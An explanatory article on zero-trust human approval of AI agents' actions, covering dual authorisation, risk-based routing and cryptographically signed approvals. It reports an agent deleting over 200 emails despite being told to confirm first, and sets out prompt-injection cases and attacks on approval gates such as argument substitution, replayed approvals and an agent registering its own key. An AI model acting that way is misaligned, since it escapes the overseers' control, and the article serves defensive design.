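# Zero-trust human approval of AI agents' actions: dual authorisation and the limits of checking through an interface

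## Basic ideas: zero trust, dual authorisation and the approval step

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Agents run commands, move money, delete records and send messages, and some of these actions are irreversible. Many systems therefore hold certain actions until a person allows or refuses them. A proposed action held this way is an approval request, and the person who decides on it is the approver. A request that appears on someone's screen while they are working with the agent is usually called a permission prompt.

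Some commercial products already include an approval step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action, or return control so that the person can change the action's details before it runs.

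Whether an approval step protects anything depends on both the surrounding software and the person who approves the action. Security engineers worked on the software side long before AI agents existed, and their work produced both zero trust and dual authorisation.

### One deletion, from instruction to execution

Suppose a retailer's marketing manager tells an agent to tidy the customer database. The agent lists the tables, counts their rows and checks when each table last changed. It finds that nothing has written to customers_2019 for fourteen months, assumes the table is a leftover copy, and proposes to delete it. But the program that pays refunds reads that table once a quarter.

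The model cannot delete anything by itself because it only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to an action. The model receives definitions of the available tools and writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. A host program executes the call and returns the result to the model. Here the tool is the database connection and the argument is the command DROP TABLE customers_2019. The host program holds the database password, so the approval step has to come after the model writes the call and before the host program executes it.

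Every request must pass through the policy enforcement point. It carries out the decisions of the policy decision point, which compares each request with the rules. The retailer's rules let the agent read every table and delete duplicate rows, but dropping a whole table needs a person's consent. So the enforcement point holds the call, and an approval request appears on a database engineer's screen. If she allows it, the enforcement point releases the call and the database deletes the table. If she refuses, the model receives an error message and goes on with the rest of the job.

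The approval step has to come before the action takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request for approval made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

What triggers the approval request also matters. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes requests that come from a rule written in advance, from an uncertain agent, or from the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. Only a rule would have stopped the retailer's deletion, because the agent was not uncertain and one short command in the middle of a clean-up looks neither unusual nor expensive.

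### Zero trust

Company networks long relied on a perimeter. A firewall blocked outsiders, but anyone who had logged in could reach many machines, so an attacker who got inside could move freely among them. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" for the alternative. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the idea in 2020 in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*.

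Zero trust is a security approach that checks each request on its own evidence and does not trust a requester because of its network location or past behaviour. NIST describes the goal as making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that designers assume is already compromised.

"Per-request" means that each request is checked, even after a successful login. NIST warns organisations against treating all later requests as equally valid because the requester once passed a basic check. Past behaviour can count as evidence, alongside the time of day or the state of the device, but it does not replace the check. One of the document's seven tenets is looser than the definition, because it allows access to be granted per session to a requester who may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". That may be good enough for a person reading files, but an agent can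 issue hundreds of commands in a session, and the later ones may have nothing in common with the first.

Least privilege means that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. The retailer could give the agent a database account that cannot drop tables. The agent's command would then fail from that account even if someone clicked to approve it. Approved deletions would run through a separate account that only the enforcement point can use.

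The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" also come from this document. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which grants or denies access, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the path to the resource accordingly. In NIST's airport example, passengers go through one checkpoint into a boarding area where everyone is treated as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply any rules to passengers who have passed it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible, and the checks should move closer to whatever they protect.

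Surapani and colleagues move the checkpoint to the individual tool call, where an agent's text turns into an effect. They also argue that an enforcement point has to be a separate component that can block the call. A sentence in the model's instructions, such as "ask before deleting anything", does not qualify, because the model obeys it only with some probability.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) applies zero trust to AI agents by holding that nobody should trust one by default, whatever its purpose or claimed capability. The framework then lets agents earn autonomy in stages. At the "Junior" stage, a person approves every action, and an agent can qualify for promotion after four weeks if approvers have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. That threshold fits poorly with zero trust, because an approver who accepts everything unread produces an acceptance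 rate of 100%. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists approval fatigue, the wearing down of approvers by too many requests, among the main risks of that stage.

The approval step therefore needs the same suspicion. A design that distrusts the agent but trusts the screen and the approver without checking them has only moved the trusted zone. The engineer's screen might show a different command from the one that will run, someone else might be using her account, or she might be in a hurry.

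### The confused deputy

Even when a system enforces permissions correctly, a program can use its permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, could write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

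Every component had followed its rules. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using for each file. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone without the authority to do something induces a program that has it to act on their behalf. Hardy favoured capabilities as a remedy. A capability is a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users could then pass the compiler only the tokens they held, and nobody would have given this user one for the billing file.

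An AI agent is a deputy of the same kind, and the misleading request can reach it inside the material it reads. Suppose a stranger writes in an order's delivery notes that the table customers_live is obsolete and should be deleted. The stranger has no access to the database, but the agent does, through the retailer's credentials. It reads the note while tidying and proposes the deletion. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection.

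Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes a call to the personnel system and then an email. The enforcement point denies both without needing to recognise the text as an attack, because the user granted permission only to read a calendar and the proposal came from an untrusted source.

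When the rules send such a request to a person, the same problem can recur. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt asking only for a yes or no turns the approver into a second confused deputy, because it doesn't show what authority a yes would grant. The retailer's engineer is allowed to drop a table, but if her screen doesn't show that the idea came from a delivery note, she may unknowingly do so on a stranger's behalf.

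### Dual authorisation and separation of duties

Dual authorisation, one response to the weakness of a single approver, allows an action to run only after two different authorised people approve it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53) lists it as control AC-3(2), also known as "two-person control", and lets each organisation choose which commands need it. At the retailer, the engineer and a colleague from the refunds team might both have to approve the deletion. A quorum, or M-of-N rule, is the general form, in which any M members of a group of N must approve, for example any two of five engineers.

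NIST warns that the two people might collude, so organisations should consider rotating the duty among staff. It also warns that waiting for a second person is risky when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. A separate control, AC-3(10), covers emergencies such as a threat to human life. It allows designated people to override the access rules under conditions set beforehand and requires an audit of the override.

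NIST intends AC-3(2) to reduce the risk from insiders, and the rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee to act alone. The retailer's problem is different, since both of its approvers may be honest and still fail to think of the refund program. AC-3(2) requires only that the two approvers have authority. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces a related control from the same catalogue, CM-5(4), which requires more for changes to system components. Under CM-5(4), both approvers must have the skills and expertise to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved. That requirement is more useful against an agent's plausible mistakes, because a second signature adds little if the signer cannot understand the command.

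Dual authorisation is different from separation of duties (control AC-5), though people often confuse them. Separation of duties divides functions among different people so that no one can abuse a privilege alone. For example, NIST says that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. The retailer could separate duties by having one person write the approval rules, another approve requests and a third keep the logs, but a single approver would still decide what happens to the table. It could also require two approvers and let both edit the logs, which would satisfy dual authorisation without separating the duties.

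### How approvers miss things

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. For example, the engineer accepts the agent's remark that the table is unused without checking which programs read from it.

Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt that a person has seen many times. After two hundred requests to drop empty temporary tables, the engineer clicks "allow" on the request to drop customers_2019 before she notices the difference.

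The catch rate of a check is the share of bad actions that it refuses. A high catch rate is of little use if the check also produces many false refusals, which are refusals of good actions. An approver who refuses everything catches every bad action but also stops all the work. Two approvers who rely on the same misleading summary will tend to miss the same bad actions, and these correlated misses make the pair weaker than two independent checks. An organisation can measure a catch rate by placing seeded test actions among the real approval requests. These are harmless imitations of bad actions, such as a proposal to drop a decoy table.

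### Verifying an approval and verifying attention

Suppose the engineer allowed the deletion, and three weeks later the refunds fail. A good record can settle much of the resulting argument. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a similar dispute, in which a client denies having approved an advertising slogan. A digitally signed approval shows which named person approved which version, and when, and any later change to the file invalidates the signature.

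Systems have to be designed so that the command that runs matches the proposal a person approved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an approval queue that failed an audit by its own builder. The software assembled commands without validating them, which weakened the link between the proposal a person had reviewed and the command that ran. Engineers know how to repair this defect.

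The engineer's click does not show what she had in mind, because "neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood" (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026). *Anumati* (2026) makes the same point about consent to written terms, where a timestamped record proves that a party agreed but not that the party understood. It proposes that, before each action, agents log the policy clause they evaluated and their reasoning. This gives an auditor more information about the agent but none about what the human approver understood, and under zero trust the agent's account of its own reasoning must also be checked.

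A person can also read a request carefully without understanding what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts show commands rather than their effects, so a request to run setup.py looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The information needed to judge an action may not be in the action at all, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes. The command DROP TABLE customers_2019, for example, contains no information about refunds, however carefully the engineer reads it.

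A system can verify who approved an action, exactly what they approved and when, but these records don't show whether the approver looked and understood. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that a declaration of human oversight is no proof of it. It recommends examining rejection rates, reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend, but cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Seeded test actions give more direct evidence. These measures all describe an approver's habits over many requests, whereas a signature approves a single request. If the engineer refuses nine planted deletions out of ten, the retailer has some reason to rely on her, but it still cannot tell from the log whether she read the request about customers_2019.

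## Choosing which actions need approval, and from how many people

An approver can read only so many requests properly in an hour, so an organisation has to choose which of its agents' actions need approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security advice from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against sending every action to a person, because approvers start approving without reading, and against sending none, because only the agent's permissions then limit the damage. The retailer should therefore sort its agent's actions by risk before the agent starts work.

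### A procedure for sorting actions

The retailer begins by listing the kinds of action its agent can take. The entry "use the database" would be too broad because it covers both counting rows and dropping tables. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn that coarse categories delay safe actions and that very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

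The retailer then asks four questions about each kind of action:

1. Can anyone undo it?
2. How much harm would it do if it were wrong?
3. Does it affect people outside the company?
4. Does it read, change or move sensitive data?

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes close equivalents of all four. It also considers how likely an error is, which increases when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complex, or the agent reads untrusted material such as web pages.

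Reversibility is easy to misjudge. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, sorted its own IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30% wait for an engineer to sign off the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, presumably because an administrator can withdraw the access, but that does not retrieve files someone copied in the meantime. The retailer should ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

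The answers lead to one of five routes. The retailer works down this list and stops at the first description that fits:

1. Forbidden: the action would weaken the controls on the agent, or no approver could realistically judge it.
2. Two approvers: it is irreversible and could do great harm.
3. One approver: it is irreversible, could do great harm, affects an outsider or moves sensitive data out of its usual system.
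4. Run and log: it changes something or reads sensitive data. The action runs at once, and someone checks a sample of the log later.
5. Run: it only reads data that is not sensitive.

Starting with the strictest route prevents three reassuring answers from outweighing one alarming answer, as they could in an average score. Huang and Zhou similarly recommend applying the rules that deny actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sending anything that matches neither to a person. An action missing from the retailer's list should also go to an approver.

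| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Harm if wrong | Affects outsiders? | Sensitive data? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rows in a table | Nothing to undo | None | No | No | Run |
| Look up one customer's address | Nothing to undo | Small | No | Yes | Run and log |
| Delete up to 500 duplicate rows | Yes, for 30 days | Small | No | Yes | Run and log |
| Email a customer about a late parcel | No | Small | Yes | Yes | One approver |
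| Drop customers_2019, with a tested backup | Yes | Large | Yes, if refunds stop | Yes | One approver |
| Pay a supplier £60,000 | Rarely | Large | Yes | Yes | Two approvers |
| Delete the only backup of the customer database | No | Large | Possibly | Yes | Two approvers |
| Give itself permission to drop tables | Only partly | Large | Possibly | Possibly | Forbidden |

Without its backup, deleting customers_2019 would be irreversible and would need two approvers. The retailer could reduce the risk further by renaming the table and waiting four months before deleting it. The quarterly refund program would fail during the wait, and an engineer could fix it in a minute by restoring the old name.

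Published advice differs on whether small, reversible changes need approval. AWS's baseline lets an agent read freely but sends even low-risk changes to one reviewer, whereas Dayos lets fully reversible changes run without approval. The table follows Dayos because checking a sample afterwards takes far less time than reviewing every change first. This is safe only if someone notices a mistake before the 30-day recovery period ends. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, AWS recommends stricter approval, by one reviewer or several, or through a separate channel.

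Software has to apply these rules to each request, and AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision. A model that reads the same material as the agent could be misled by the same text, such as a delivery note that describes a deletion as routine maintenance. Fixed rules should decide, based on the type of action, its target, and signals such as the time of day or a sudden rise in requests. Surapani and colleagues add that a risk score should never override an absolute prohibition. The retailer could let unusual signals move an action to a stricter route but never to a looser one.

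### What official bodies ask for

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before they run. Their examples are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. They also want requests to delete logs or audit records quarantined until a person has reviewed and approved them. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

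Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and they may not leave that decision to the agent. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They provide no scale or thresholds, so each organisation has to set its own. They do say categorically that agents must not change their own privileges.

The guidance never recommends two human approvers. Its closest recommendation is that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Additional agents cost little, but a misleading delivery note that they all read could make them miss the same problem. They work as an automated check and do not replace a second person.

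The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If organisations follow this advice, human approval mainly serves to stop an agent that strays from such a task. A retailer that lets an agent propose £60,000 payments has gone further than the agencies recommend.

The Australian Government's technical standard for its own departments is looser. It includes human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions, but also accepts a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which a person supervises the system and can step in. That person would be too late to stop a deletion that finishes in under a second.

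Older security standards do require two people for some of the same actions. NIST's control AU-9(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*, covers moving or deleting the audit records that an organisation designates. The same site's *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* gives the equivalent control for backups. As with system changes under CM-5(4), both people need the relevant expertise. AU-9(5) makes the same allowance for safety emergencies as the general dual authorisation control, but CP-9(7) does not, perhaps because an emergency rarely calls for destroying a backup. SPARTA, a catalogue of spacecraft security measures, requires "dual authentication" before any command with unrecoverable consequences.

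### Two people under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on a camera feed, and not for approving an agent's actions. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. At a football ground, for example, two members of staff would each compare the camera image with a photograph of a banned fan before anyone turned him away.

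The word "separately" makes this stricter than a rule that only counts approvals, because a colleague who only endorses the first person's conclusion has not verified anything. But recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and allows one of them to be the person operating the system.

The two-person rule has a broad exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

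Nobody has to comply with this requirement yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives its original date as 2 August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (text on EUR-Lex), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

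The rest of Article 14 applies to all high-risk systems and sets no number of approvers. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Surapani and colleagues warn that the high-risk category is narrower than people often assume. Some agents used in recruitment or health care may qualify, but the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that do not materially influence a decision, unless the system profiles people. The retailer's database agent is probably outside the high-risk category.

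### How many approvers the rules would occupy

Suppose the retailer runs 50 agents and each takes 20 actions an hour, which makes 1,000 actions. The number of people the approvals keep fully busy is:

people = actions per hour × share sent for approval × approvers per request × minutes per approver ÷ 60

| Share sent for approval | Approvers per request | Minutes per approver | Total minutes per hour | People occupied |
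|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 400 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 100 | 1.7 |

Dual authorisation for 10% of actions takes twice the labour of a single approver. If better sorting reduces the share to 1%, the retailer can have two approvers spend five minutes each on a request, instead of one spending two minutes, and still use half the labour that a single approver needed at 10%.

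These figures are minimums because they leave no time for breaks and assume that requests arrive evenly. An average need for 1.7 people requires at least two on duty, each busy for 83% of the hour, and requests that arrive together will wait. When nobody answers in time, AWS advises passing the request to someone else or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

A share of 1% is realistic for some kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate the retailer would have eight irreversible actions an hour. If two people each spent five minutes on every one, they would do 80 minutes of work an hour, equivalent to 1.3 people working full time. However, Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and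 almost half of them came from software engineering, where developers can undo many changes. For an agent that mostly emails customers, the share would be much larger.

About 73% of the calls in the same sample appeared to involve a person in some way. If the retailer required a two-minute approval for the same share of its agents' actions, it would need 24 people to do the approving.

If an organisation doesn't decide which actions need approval, its users will. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move towards active monitoring. That is a sensible way to supervise changes to code that a developer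 can restore, but interrupting an agent cannot reverse a payment it has already made.

The retailer can also save time by approving larger units of work. Dayos's engineers approve a proposed fix for a whole ticket, which may involve many commands. If each ticket took 20 actions, the retailer's 1,000 actions would make 50 tickets. Sending 30% of them to one engineer for five minutes each would occupy 1.25 people. The enforcement point would then have to block any command outside the approved fix.

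### When small permitted actions add up

The procedure rates each action separately, which leaves the aggregation problem: many small permitted actions can add up to one that would have needed approval. At the retailer, dropping customers_2019 needs an approver, while deleting up to 500 duplicate rows does not. Suppose the table has 40,000 rows and the agents' test for duplicates wrongly matches all of them. The 50 agents could then empty the table in about five minutes with 80 permitted deletions. The recovery copies would last 30 days, but the refund program might not read the table for another two months.

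Payments have the same weakness. If the retailer requires two approvers only above £10,000, an agent can pay a £60,000 invoice in six instalments of £10,000, which each need only one approver. A different person might approve each instalment, without anyone seeing the total.

Small disclosures of information can also add up. One address lookup is harmless, but 40,000 of them produce a copy of the customer list. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contact data and infers relationships that none of these sources revealed. They compare this to an old problem in database security, where someone extracts a protected fact through a series of queries that each look safe. The order of actions can matter as well. An agent with permission to read a confidential file and to send email could leak the file by reading it and then emailing its contents.

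Cumulative limits reduce the risk. The policy decision point keeps a running total and moves an action to a stricter route once the total passes a threshold. For example, the retailer could require an approver once 500 rows have been deleted from any table in one day, and add up all payments to the same supplier within a month. Huang and Zhou recommend rate limits and budget caps as outer layers of containment, for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

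The retailer has to choose carefully what each total covers. A daily limit of 500 rows per agent would allow 50 agents to delete 25,000 rows a day, so the limit should apply to the table across all agents. A daily limit alone would let the agents empty the table in 80 days, so the retailer also needs a limit over a longer period. When a limit stops an action, the approver needs to see the total, because each batch of 500 deletions looks harmless by itself.

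Standing approvals, which let a reviewer approve a pattern once so that matching actions run without further approval, need similar limits. AWS advises tying each one to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, and making it revocable. It also advises excluding higher-risk actions or asking for confirmation again at intervals. These conditions restrict which actions can run but not how many, so a standing approval to pay one supplier up to £10,000 at a time would still need a limit on the monthly total.

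Nobody has yet found a general way to set these limits according to the task. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanism with seven requirements, one of which was to limit an agent's cumulative use of information to what its task needs. Eight families did not address that requirement, and two met it only partially. Those two track where information came from or restrict where it may go, but neither calculates how much information a task should use.

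That calculation is hard because the right amount depends on an instruction in ordinary language. "Tidy the customer database" might justify thousands of deletions, while answering one customer's question needs a single lookup. A fixed limit that suits the first task offers little protection during the second, and a tighter one wrongly blocks actions the first task needs. Risk is similarly hard to measure. Anthropic could examine its customers' tool calls only one at a time, so 80 deletions that together emptied a table could each count as reversible.

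## Enforcing an approval outside the agent and outside the screen

Sorting actions by risk doesn't help if the agent can run a risky one without approval. The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent to ask first. This instruction failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email.

### The email deletion incident

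OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, so Yue connected it to her much larger real one and asked which messages it would archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she summarised her instruction as "confirm before acting".

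Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives compaction as the likely cause. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software condenses the earlier part. Yue's instruction was apparently lost during compaction. She had already removed instructions that told the agent to be proactive, but this did not prevent the deletions.

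Better compaction might have kept the instruction, but OpenClaw could delete mail without any other component checking whether Yue had agreed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A message telling the agent to stop is not necessarily enforced either. A reliable stop cancels the agent's credential, and *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires such a cancellation to take effect immediately everywhere the agent connects.

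Even an agent that asks for approval may accept it from the wrong person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from a two-week security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

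### The enforcement sequence

The following sequence combines parts of several designs published in 2026 and is designed to meet both conditions. Suppose the retailer has a tested backup of customers_2019, so its rules require one approver for the deletion. The retailer splits its enforcement point into two programs, a gateway that receives proposals and an executor that holds the database account that can drop tables. Both run on machines that the agent cannot log in to.

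The agent has no credential for dropping tables, so it can only submit a proposal. Withholding the credential matters more than the gateway's rules. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent systems to an external gateway but left their built-in file, shell and web tools on. The models used those tools for the sensitive actions and never called the gateway.

The agent's proposal names a tool and its arguments, and the gateway adds facts that it has checked for itself:

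| Field | Sample value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | drop_table | Agent |
| Target | shop_live.customers_2019 | Agent, with the full name added by the gateway |
| Also delete dependent objects | No | Agent |
| State of the target | 40,000 rows, last written 12 March 2025, backup 1182 present | Gateway |
| Requester | agent-17 | Gateway |
| Executor | db-executor-1 | Gateway |
| Version of the rules | deletions-v12 | Gateway |
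| Expires | 14 May 2026, 10:17 | Gateway |

The agent's explanation, "unused copy of the customer table", is not part of this record because it has no effect on what will run. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) lets the approver sign the agent's stated reason alongside the action. This preserves evidence of what the agent claimed, which could be useful if the claim later turns out to be false.

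The gateway then writes the record in one fixed form and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the record changes. Without a fixed form, two programs could write the same fields in a different order or with different spacing and get different hashes. A standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme fixes both the order and the spacing. The record's meaning must also be unambiguous. If the retailer has a customers_2019 table in both its live and its test database, the short name could refer to either. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) warns that if two different operations can produce the same written form, even a strong hash will be identical for both.

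The engineer approves on her phone, using a passkey. A passkey is a private key that the phone uses to sign data after she unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. Anyone with the matching public key can check her signature, but only the private key can produce one. In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the phone signs this value:

challenge = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the record in its fixed form, H is the hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label is a fixed text that prevents a signature made for some other purpose from passing as an approval. The value r is a random number that can be used only once. Schrock requires such numbers to have at least 128 bits, which makes them practically impossible to guess. The expiry time is inside o, so the signature covers it too.

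An ordinary one-time code would not give the same protection, because it is not tied to a specific action, and an agent that obtained it could use it to approve a different one. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European payment rules already require the code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, and that changing either makes the code invalid.

Existing passkeys can sign approvals of this kind without modification. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses them to sign a mandate, a statement that limits an agent's actions. Its records use separate flags for an agent acting within its mandate and for a person approving one specific action, so an auditor can tell the two apart.

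The signature goes to the executor, which works through these steps in order:

1. Mark the one-use number as used, and refuse the request if the number was already used or has expired.
2. Check that the record names this executor and has not expired.
3. Recompute the challenge from the stored record and check the signature against the engineer's registered public key.
4. Check with the policy decision point that the current rules still allow the action and that the engineer still has authority to approve it.
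5. Lock the table against changes and compare its current state with the state in the record.
6. Build the command from the stored record, run it and log the result.

In Yu and colleagues' protocol, the one-use number is used up even if a later check fails. The engineer may then have to sign again after a harmless error, but nobody can keep retrying with the same number.

TYPO3's *ADR-132* describes two related defects that developers of TYPO3, a system for managing websites, found in their own approval software. One screen allowed approval of a batch of agent actions that it had never displayed. Another checked the batch before claiming it for execution, so the batch could change between the two steps. The developers fixed both by making the code that displays a batch and the code that verifies it use the same hash calculation.

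Each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Kodathala points out that someone with full control of the log could rewrite all of it undetected unless a copy of the latest hash exists elsewhere.

The software adds almost no delay. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to return a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey signature, not counting network time. The engineer's reading time adds far more delay.

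### Changes after approval

Suppose the engineer signs at 10:04, and the agent then resubmits the proposal with "also delete dependent objects" changed to yes. The command would also delete any saved reports built on the table. The new record has a different hash, so her signature does not match it and the executor does not run the command. As a further safeguard, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway runs only its stored copy of the approved action. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

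Reusing an old approval can be as dangerous as altering one. Suppose the deletion goes ahead and an engineer restores the table from its backup because somebody needs it. The agent still has the tidying job in its notes and submits the same approval again. The signature is genuine, but the one-use number has already been used, so the executor refuses. An expiry time alone would not be enough, because an agent could send the same £5,000 payment many times in fifteen minutes.

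This protection depends on a shared list of used numbers. If the retailer ran two executors with separate lists, the same approval could work once on each. The record above avoids this by naming a single executor. Schrock warns that checking a receipt offline cannot prove that the approval is still unused on every other system.

Legitimate retries need separate handling. The executor might drop the table but lose its network connection before reporting success, so the agent tries again. For review requests, *ZeroGate* (2026) returns the original signed response when an agent repeats a request under the same identifier, and refuses a different request that reuses that identifier. The retailer could apply the same rule to execution, so that a retry returns the original result without running the command again.

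The target can also change while the agent's proposal stays the same. Suppose a colleague adds 300 refund records to customers_2019 at 10:09. The engineer approved deleting a table that nobody had written to for fourteen months, and that description is no longer true. Zhu and colleagues address this with an optional "state witness". The server takes and hashes a small snapshot of the target before approval and again just before execution. If the hashes differ, the server refuses to execute the action, and the agent should prepare a new proposal and obtain a new approval.

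The executor locks the table before the comparison so that no one can write to it between the comparison and the deletion. If the database supports it, the lock, the comparison and the deletion should form a single transaction.

Kodathala and colleagues tested several of these attacks in simulation. When an approval covered a whole run or session, every attempt to substitute arguments, replay a used approval or redirect an approved file path to a different file succeeded. All of these attacks failed against their gateway. They also audited existing agent systems, and in four of the eight they could assess on this point, the action could be changed after approval.

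Standing approvals weaken this protection because they cover more than one action. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway limits each one to a single tool and session and caps the number of uses. An approval can allow any amount up to a maximum, but it must fix the recipient. In one test, a simulated approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them. When this approver also had an "allow similar" option, attacks that tried to reach a new recipient succeeded 70% of the time, up from 30%, because one careless click also approved later actions.

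### What each check removes

| Component | What trusting it would assume | Check that removes the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It proposes only what the user wants and waits for an answer | It has no credential for the action, and the executor requires a signature |
| Agent's explanation | It describes the action truthfully | The executor ignores it, and the approver sees the stored record separately |
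| Screen | It shows the action that will run | Trusted software builds the display from the stored record |
| Approver's session | The person clicking is the engineer | Each approval needs a new passkey signature, so a logged-in browser is not enough |
| Approver's device | The engineer is holding it and nobody has tampered with it | A fingerprint or PIN protects a lost phone, but malware on the phone remains a risk |
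| Executor | It runs only approved actions | Its account has few permissions and a separate system keeps its log; ideally the target checks the signature too |

An agent that can control a web browser could click "allow" itself if the engineer is logged in to the approval page in that browser, but it could not produce her passkey signature as long as the passkey is on a device it cannot reach.

Kodathala and colleagues analysed their design with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. Even when every check works, the main guarantee, that the gateway runs only what a person approved, depends on three conditions. The approver must decide from the trusted part of the display and ignore the agent's explanation. The page must show the same action that it asks the phone to sign, because a passkey does not display what it signs. And only the approver may register her first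 passkey. When the researchers dropped any one of these conditions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the last condition, for example, an agent could register its own key in the approver's name and approve its own requests.

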